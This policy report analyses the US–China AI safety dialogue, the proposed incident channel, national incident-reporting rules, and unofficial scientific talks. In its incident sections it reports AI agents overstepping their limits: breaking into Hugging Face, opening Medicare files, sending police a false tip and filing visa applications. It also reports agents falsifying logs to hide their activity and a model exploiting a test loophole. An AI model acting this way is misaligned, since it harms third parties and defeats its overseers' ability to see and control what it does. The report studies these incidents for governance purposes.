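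The drawback is that the AI safety talks now depend on whether the two countries can agree about soybeans and rare earths. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials who are supposed to discuss AI will also be disputing tariffs.

Bessent leads on AI mainly because he leads on trade. The departure of David Sacks as the White House's AI adviser in March also left him room for a larger role. Bessent takes a harder line on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling chips to the country, according to KJZZ. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury helped to draft the November restrictions. Bessent's stance may have helped the dialogue, since critics in Washington would find it hard to accuse him of being soft on Beijing. But the Treasury does not test frontier models. The government's main testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department,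 and an exchange of testing practice would need the centre's staff.

The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. He has about two years left in office, and the Geneva talks are not an encouraging precedent for what happens after a president leaves. Trouble could come as early as January, when the new Congress meets. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Bloomberg that Democrats intended to press for stricter chip controls then.

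The US government uses binding law to restrict the chips that China can buy or rent, but relies on voluntary arrangements for the safety of American models. Chip controls may slow Chinese developers, which could in theory give American developers time to be more careful, but the controls do not require them to use the time that way.

Beijing seems to see the controls as a measure of how serious Washington is. In May, Fudan University called chips the most practical and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Washington had just approved about ten Chinese companies to each buy up to 75,000 H200s, Nvidia's second-best chip, though none had arrived. On that test, relations had worsened by November, while the dialogue was getting started. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and Bessent said there had been few orders.

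### What sceptics and supporters expect

Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University thinks China got what it wanted from the year's three summits, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said the United States had "gained nothing" strategically. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called Shenzhen the friendliest of the three meetings, but doubted that summits would change relations much and warned against "excessive illusions".

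These critics were mostly judging the whole relationship between the two countries. The United States wanted China to buy more farm goods and ease access to rare earths, and it got little of either. That doesn't show that talking about AI is useless, because China might delay soybean purchases and still want to hear about a runaway AI agent.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes a criticism that applies more directly to AI. An endorsement by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn. The events since May support this. The two leaders have met three times and discussed AI each time, but their governments have not published a threshold, a list of incidents or the name of an agency responsible for following up. Both countries have people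 who could do this work, but nobody has publicly assigned it to them.

Supporters judged the talks by a lower standard. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September steps mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Even Rogers Pay of Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing, called the November meeting "actually a significant step", given the American elections and the Nvidia scandal. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, expected only stability from the next summit and said "that's enough".

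The talks are defensible as confidence-building measures. Two rivals that may soon face a dangerous AI incident are better off knowing whom to call, and they cannot easily build that relationship during an emergency. The talks have also continued through a new round of chip controls, though many people expected them not to.

Stability alone does not make the talks a substitute for regulation, and they have not changed what any developer in either country must do. Outsiders cannot check whether the governments are keeping their promises, since the only specific pledges concern military decisions and the November pledge has no public text. The governments may have learned from each other in private, but they have published nothing to show it. The proposed exchange of testing practice and the incident channel could eventually help with inspection and disclosure, but the governments have yet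 to say which incidents would trigger a warning through the channel.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariff cuts and the trade truce are likely to dominate. They could make useful progress on AI without agreeing on new limits by publishing a date for the next session of the dialogue and a single text on military decisions, signed by both governments.

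## The US–China incident channel and the domestic reporting it needs

The planned incident channel comes closer to performing a function of safety law, disclosure, than anything else the US–China talks have produced. But private companies run most frontier models, so a government can usually pass on only what a company has noticed and reported.

### What a useful warning requires

For a warning to help the country that receives it, several things have to happen in order:

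1. The developer notices that a model has done something dangerous and establishes that the model was its own.
2. It tells its own government, quickly and with evidence.
3. Officials compare the incident with a threshold that both countries have agreed on.
4. A named office contacts a named counterpart, who is on duty and has the authority to respond.
5. The message tells the recipient how to protect itself without giving away secrets, such as how the model got round its safeguards.
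6. The recipient replies, if only to confirm that it has understood.

The two governments have publicly agreed only that there should be a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Bessent on 10 November described a direct line, still being set up, that either country could use to promptly warn the other about serious incidents. The Shenzhen summit nine days later clarified nothing, and Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, found little new in Beijing's account in *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). Neither government has published a threshold, a contact, a rule on secrecy or a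 promise to reply, though they may have agreed on some of these in private.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks Washington and Beijing must each begin by requiring their leading AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, he told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and thinks its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

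Lee and Hedlin make much the same argument in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of an article for Project Syndicate. They say that leading companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need.

### Who has to tell a government

Several jurisdictions already require reports of some kind, but they differ on who must report and what triggers the duty.

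| Jurisdiction | Who must report | Main trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
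| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| US federal government | Nobody, under any AI-specific law | None | None |

The EU's reporting duty is the broadest that applies to AI developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, while California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold. California's law covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and the agents involved apparently hurt nobody. Even the EU does not require outside investigations or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. GovAI therefore recommends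 independent investigations of the worst cases. It also wants reporting rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require reports from the operator of the network that suffers an incident. If a rogue AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, the bank would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer might not have to, since its own network would be unharmed. In November, Wang Ruomeng promised AI rules that would make developers disclose incidents, which could close this gap.

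Beijing also has to decide which agency would receive such reports. Lee and Hedlin note that the Cyberspace Administration of China has recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. But the Administration shares oversight of AI with the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies, and China has no central agency that specialises in AI safety. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same argument, adds that many of the best experts work at private institutes, which cannot make companies hand over internal logs.

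Chinese developers will probably have incidents to report. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites an American security firm's finding that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a test environment. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. The study covered public, voluntary reporting, so Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public. Open models create a further difficulty for both countries, because a developer may never learn what its model did when other people downloaded it and ran it themselves.

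### The missing federal duty in the United States

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no federal law generally requires American developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Because this test measures financial importance, a company whose model escapes its controls without costing anyone much money could easily have no duty to disclose the escape under this rule. State laws require notice when personal data leaks. A company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody has yet lost data or money.

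The White House Accord does not fill the gap because it neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets reporting deadlines, according to Lee and Hedlin. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has tried to fill it by telling companies to report. Within a week, it declared that reporting incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, told CNBC that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

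TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* overstated the instruction by presenting it as the start of mandatory accountability under state supervision. UA.News noted that the report of the new duty specified no sanctions and no way to check compliance. The force is not a regulator, so other bodies would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

In mid-October the force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). By November it had changed its approach and asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, hoping the companies would report more, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

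Offering companies legal protection for incident reports is sensible but limited. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when, which gives its lawyers a good reason to keep the report short. GovAI also suggests trying legal protection for early reports, but in addition to mandatory reporting. If reporting stays voluntary, a company can accept the protection for incidents it would have disclosed anyway and leave the others unreported.

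### Which incidents would justify a call

The US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, have begun to define an incident. Their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask companies to report both voluntarily to NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

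These definitions are useful to engineers but would make a poor threshold for calling Beijing, because they include failures that never leave a company's test environment and exclude actions that an attacker instructed an agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. A terrorist's use of an obedient model to attack a Chinese hospital would not count as a control incident, even though misuse by non-state actors was the danger Bessent emphasised in May.

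Stan reported that before the September summit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That leaves each government to decide what threatens the other's security. Specialists gave VOA more concrete examples. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

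Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings than Chan's, because an agent usually has to get into a system before it can damage it. It would also produce many more warnings. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts about 30 disclosures by four American developers, between July and October 2026, of unauthorised actions by their agents. By his tally, the true number of incidents is probably above 80, and about half reached an outside party. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has an interest in a high figure. Still, if officials used the channel for every minor intrusion, their counterparts might soon stop treating its messages as urgent.

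Liu Chong, a Chinese security analyst, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. This looks like the best way to reconcile the two triggers. At the lowest level, technical staff could exchange a written notice about an intrusion that did no harm. At the highest, an incident near nuclear systems would go straight to the leaders. China already grades cybersecurity incidents by severity, which gives the governments a starting point. The American agencies list severity scores for control incidents as future work, and for now they ask each company to set its own. An American official deciding whether to call Beijing might therefore find that two companies had rated the same incident differently.

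One reported event would have tested any scale. According to TRT Haber, CNN reported in September that a US military AI system had produced a false report about nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship. Military aircraft took off before officials noticed the mistake. If the account is right, the armed forces were operating the system themselves and needed no law to make them report to the government. They would have had to be willing to admit the error to China, and the crisis communication memorandum that the two militaries have promised may be the better place to arrange that.

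### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until 20 July, according to its August technical report. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

The victim therefore knew about the attack before the developer did. Even a perfect reporting law would not have let OpenAI warn anyone on the day the attack began, because the company did not know it had anything to report. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of their model's involvement. Under that deadline, a report could have arrived as late as 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended.

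By then it was too late to send a warning through a channel, though an explanation could still matter a great deal. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Beijing would have had a week to suspect American intelligence before OpenAI realised what had happened. China might have doubted the explanation, since a government caught spying would have an obvious reason to blame a runaway agent. Washington would have needed evidence, such as logs from OpenAI, and would have had to decide how much of it to share with a rival.

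Reporting would have depended largely on OpenAI's goodwill. The company had to tell Brussels about a serious incident but had no general duty to tell Washington, which would be making the call to Beijing. Officials would then have needed a threshold for making that call. The break-in fits Triolo's trigger, because Hugging Face is an American company, but it probably does not fit Chan's. Whether it counted as a national security threat would have been a matter of opinion. In July there was no contact to call and no agreed form of reply, because Trump and Xi did not agree to the channel until September.

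### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to report it, and the split, which matters for anyone drafting a law, is unclear. In another case, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, but then told the police within about a week. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had committed in May.

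Reporting deadlines would have done little about that, since the clock in these laws generally starts when a company learns of an incident. A company that does not look for incidents can go months without reporting one and still comply with New York's 72-hour deadline. A reporting law therefore needs to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records that the agents cannot alter. The American agencies recommend both, along with a way for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. Their guidance is voluntary, and a TechRadar article criticises it for addressing developers instead of the organisations their agents break into. That criticism is a little unfair, because one of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but the guidance gives those parties no right to be told about an incident.

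The planned channel would also not cover the Medicare breach. The victim was in neither the United States nor China, so the breach would not meet Triolo's trigger, and Australia would not receive the channel's messages. Australia's leader signed September's call for control of frontier models, which asks governments to report serious incidents to one another. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* lists 22 initial signatories, from 20 countries and the European Union. Neither the United States nor China signed. A channel between the two could still prevent the most dangerous misunderstandings, but most countries whose systems an American or Chinese AI agent might break into would have to rely on the developer or on their own security staff.

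### What earlier agreements suggest

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the AI channel to a nuclear hotline. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate them and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. Both sides used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 to explain their naval movements. According to the Tribune, the comparison holds only up to a point, because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and without a threshold nobody knows when to use a hotline.

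In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a written threshold for reporting nuclear incidents. Each would immediately notify the other of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. They could do this without regulating any company, because both governments owned their nuclear weapons and commanded the people who handled them. If the United States and China agreed on a threshold for AI incidents, each government would still depend on private developers to tell it when one had occurred.

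In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the American and Soviet governments set rules for manoeuvring and signalling after their ships and aircraft had been harassing one another dangerously. Naval officers from both sides also met every year to review incidents since their last meeting. These reviews continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, partly because professionals ran them with little publicity. American and Chinese AI testers could hold similar reviews. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested that the two governments might begin by exchanging information about recent incidents, which would let them practise on cases that were no longer urgent. However, the governments that signed the naval agreement owned the navies it covered, just as governments that made nuclear agreements owned the weapons.

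The closest precedent is probably the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, because it also covers civilian facilities. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. If an accident could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, a state must notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must say what happened, where and when, and it must name an authority and a contact point. The United States and China are both parties.

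The convention settles the threshold and the contact, two steps the AI channel still lacks, and it covers any country at risk, as Australia would want. It also supports Triolo's argument. A government can keep such a promise because it licenses its nuclear plants and can require operators to report accidents. Reporting duties are even more important for AI because an agent can delete or falsify the record of what it did, whereas neighbouring countries eventually detected the radiation from Chernobyl.

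American officials have also struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in past crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a direct line had linked the two defence ministries for years. Equipment was not the problem either time. Chinese leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position, and accepting a call in a crisis can look like a concession.

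An AI channel could reduce this problem by starting with technical staff. A duty officer could confirm receipt of a warning within an hour without conceding anything about blame, and leave the political reply to someone more senior. The governments could also test the line regularly, so that silence during an emergency would be conspicuous. However, no agreement can guarantee an answer if one government decides that refusing to talk is useful.

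### Whether voluntary reports would be enough

There is a reasonable case for opening the channel before either country has a reporting law. The United States has only a few frontier developers, and officials can telephone all of them. Companies have often reported incidents without a law requiring it. For example, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice version of the form failed to load. China's government has enough authority over its companies to demand information informally. Waiting for Congress could leave the two countries without a channel when they most need one.

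The governments should probably open the channel on that basis, but they should not expect too much from it. GovAI notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, the companies involved, breached organisations and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. A government that depends on voluntary reports cannot tell whether a month without reports means that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. The other government cannot tell either, and may take a late warning as concealment when Washington itself found out late. Triolo's condition is therefore more a limit on how far either side can trust the channel than a reason to delay it.

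Federal bills to require incident reporting, including the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The November elections may have improved their chances. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that supermajorities of both houses might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. To support an incident channel, the reports would also have to go to an agency with technical staff on duty at all hours, because a congressional committee is badly placed to warn Beijing overnight. Trump could veto such a law, but that would block the reports his own channel needs.

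## Unofficial talks among scientists and former officials

American and Chinese specialists had been discussing accidents with military AI in unofficial (Track 2) talks for almost seven years when their governments agreed to an incident channel in September 2026. The talks continued while the two governments were not discussing AI. Supporters say the talks also prepared some of the official agreements, but that is much harder to establish.

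### Why unofficial talks can go on when governments stop

R. David Edelman, a former American official now at MIT, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) why unofficial talks are attractive. Experts can look for places where two countries' policies might overlap, while both governments keep "total deniability". If an idea goes badly or becomes public too early, officials can truthfully say they never proposed it. Experts also have more time than officials, who Edelman said can't hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies on every question and so depend on outsiders to do some of the thinking.

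Participants can speak freely because the talks are unofficial, but for the same reason they cannot promise that a government will share a warning or that a company will delay a model. Officials may also ignore their recommendations.

Politics also affects unofficial talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who has taken part in them since 2019, said that each round of sanctions made them harder. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), she wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants them to be able to talk without worrying that this will make later travel or academic exchanges harder, and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

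### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. The organisers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the statement from the fifth.

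| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines that no developer may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for emergencies | International agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
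| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Mandatory safety evaluations and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | Testing before release, controls on access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The Beijing red lines are the best-known result. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to ban systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

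Two months later, ministers in Seoul included deception and unauthorised copying in their description of severe risk. This closely matches the red lines, but companies and testers were already studying both dangers in 2023, so the ministers could have taken them from other sources. The organisers report that senior Chinese officials had responded enthusiastically to the red lines, but China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement.

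In July 2025, sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists in Shanghai warned that some existing systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. By that account, developers were already close to the red line on deception or over it, and nobody had the authority to stop them. The new demand that red lines be "verifiable" was sensible, because otherwise a developer and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether a model had deceived anyone.

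People who sign these statements do not bind even their own employers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, endorsed the red lines in March 2024, and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments that May. By December 2025 the company had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

The scientists have never presented their meetings as an alternative to law. In Venice they wanted developers to prove to "domestic authorities" that their systems would not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In London they proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted these thresholds set in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not say whether the compact should be a treaty or a set of matching national laws, but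 in most countries the legislature would have to approve either. The proposal is similar to the unfinished plan from Seoul, except that it would be legally binding.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua exchange

Talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have concentrated on military AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started the talks, and the first round was in October 2019. The ninth round had taken place by February 2024 and the fourteenth by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* So the talks continued through the two years when the official dialogue lapsed.

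The organisers had to create some trust before they could discuss anything sensitive. They published nothing for the first few years and left time for dinners and private conversations. Chris Meserole, who helped found the exchange at Brookings, thought the most valuable early step was a set of memos in which each team described how AI systems fail. As he explained in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), if each country believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers, each has an excuse to neglect its own safeguards. The memos made that excuse harder to use, at least among the people who read them.

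The teams later worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios and wrote them so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, she mixed Americans and Chinese on the same side. Each team tended to propose scenarios about the dangers that worried it most, so the proposals were informative too.

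They also compiled a glossary, because they kept finding that they meant different things by the same words. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report "consensus on 25 terms", though they say that differences remained over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) explains, however, that for the first six terms the teams compared their governments' published definitions and did not try to write a shared one.

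A comparison of this kind can show negotiators where they are likely to misunderstand each other, though it can't supply the definitions for a treaty.

By April 2024 the two teams agreed that people must control, and be responsible for, any final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war. Almost none of this concerns the companies that develop frontier models, so the exchange could do little to replace regulation of those companies, even if both governments adopted every recommendation.

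### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers met at the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 to decide which technical problems in AI safety most needed work. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), builds on Bengio's International AI Safety Report and sorts the problems into three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

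In these groups, the researchers looked for subjects on which competitors could work together. Their test was whether a piece of research would make everyone safer without giving anyone much of an advantage. They compared such cooperation with aviation, where rival manufacturers share safety information because a crash damages confidence in the whole industry. Better ways to measure risk and methods for checking whether somebody is keeping an agreement pass this test fairly easily, but techniques that make a model more capable do not.

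It's a good test but hard to apply, because safety research can turn out to have commercial value. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make the models follow human intentions. The same method made chatbots much more useful and became the basis of a large industry. A company or government that had shared it as pure safety research would have given away a commercial advantage.

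Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) describes its purpose as persuading governments and companies to invest enough for safety research to keep up with AI's capabilities. Participants came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei and CAICT, a Chinese government research academy. Singapore also leads much of the joint testing in the network of AI institutes, which does not include China. Singapore is therefore one of the few places where Chinese and Western specialists can compare their work, though neither edition of the *Consensus* obliges anyone to fund or publish anything.

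### Whether unofficial work shaped official agreements

The best evidence that unofficial talks have influenced governments is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reported the same principle seven months earlier, so their exchange could have influenced the statement. However, most of the people who claim a connection took part in the exchange or funded it.

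Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped fund the work, said that progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is doubtful, because the teams had agreed on the principle before they published the glossary in August 2024. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said only that he was proud the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts already agreed on.

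Edelman makes a more careful argument in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* He recalls that serious defence officials in both countries once suspected the other of putting AI in or near its nuclear command system. He writes that experts helped to dispel such fears and kept the conversation going when formal contact had stopped, and that quiet official diplomacy then sped up the result. This account is plausible and gives both kinds of talks some credit, but it comes from a participant.

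The American half of the agreement also has a simpler explanation. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review had committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" in October 2022, when Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy. He joined the exchange afterwards, so the experts may have taken the idea from the government as much as the government took it from them. The exchange most likely helped by showing Americans that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle too, and perhaps by making it familiar in Beijing. Confirming that would take testimony from the Chinese officials who approved the statement.

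In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Brookings–Tsinghua exchange "helped lay the groundwork" for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. They give no evidence for this, and MacCarthy is himself a fellow at Brookings. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in the exchange, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic". He said that the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda, which suggests that any groundwork the exchange laid did not include agreement on what the officials would discuss.

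For the 2026 dialogue, the evidence is again mostly timing. The London scientists warned about non-state actors in April, and Bessent named the same danger in May. But Anthropic had recently shown how well its Mythos model could find weaknesses in software, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as the event that changed minds in Washington. Xiao proposed emergency contact points for AI incidents in an article on 3 September. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The American proposal was probably in preparation before Xiao's article appeared. The experts had at least worked out some of the options by the time governments wanted them, which is useful even if something else prompted governments to act.

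### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

Supporters of scientific diplomacy often cite the Pugwash conferences. The first brought together 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War in a Canadian fishing village in July 1957. Six years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

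The conferences' influence is easiest to trace in the argument over underground tests. Washington wanted inspectors to visit Soviet sites to check that apparent earthquakes were not bombs, and Moscow suspected that the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for visits. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's government wanted more inspections, and the negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. The tests it banned could be detected from abroad, so it did not need the black boxes.

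Scholars disagree about how much credit the Pugwash conferences deserve for the 1963 test ban treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that scientists and other private citizens working across borders helped to change Soviet policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives more weight to public protest against nuclear testing. The Cuban missile crisis and Moscow's quarrel with Beijing also gave the leaders reasons to agree, so the effect of the conferences can't be isolated.

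Pugwash probably mattered most by preparing people who later worked in government. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow conference in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser early the next year. He already knew Soviet scientists and how they thought about detection. Today's AI safety exchanges could have a similar effect if their participants enter government, but that effect may take years to appear, and an administration that distrusts such people can choose not to appoint them.

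### Who takes part and what they might give away

Critics can fairly call the participants unrepresentative. The International Dialogues list 47 signatories, almost all from the first three meetings, and 11 of them signed all three statements. People who think catastrophic risk is exaggerated have little reason to attend, so the statements are poor evidence of what most AI researchers believe, though better evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific measures. The Brookings exchange has included more disagreement. Hass noticed that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical that human-level AI would arrive soon, or at all.

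Both exchanges could still use a wider mix of skills. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear laboratory Sandia, recommends bringing in more scientists and technical specialists, who can tell whether a proposed safeguard would work.

A more serious objection is that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state, so an American might mistake Beijing's position for a scientist's private judgement. Tsinghua is a public university, and Fu Ying spent her career in government. Xiao and Zhu say that the two institutions invited official observers and sent reports to their governments. If serving officials did attend, those rounds were, strictly speaking, Track 1.5.

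The usual reply is that these connections make the talks useful. Soviet scientists also needed their government's permission to attend Pugwash, and their ideas could hardly have reached Khrushchev without officials to hear them. The American participants have government connections too, as Kahl's career shows. This argument is a convincing defence of the talks as a channel between governments. It is less convincing when the same people present their agreement as independent scientific judgment, because a Chinese signature may reflect what Beijing will tolerate more than what the signatory thinks.

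*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warns that participants in unofficial talks could unintentionally disclose how advanced their country's offensive AI is. A detailed discussion of how to defend a power grid could also help somebody attack one. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), however, former American officials argue that official talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Information can move in both directions, so neither government can assume that it will learn more than it reveals.

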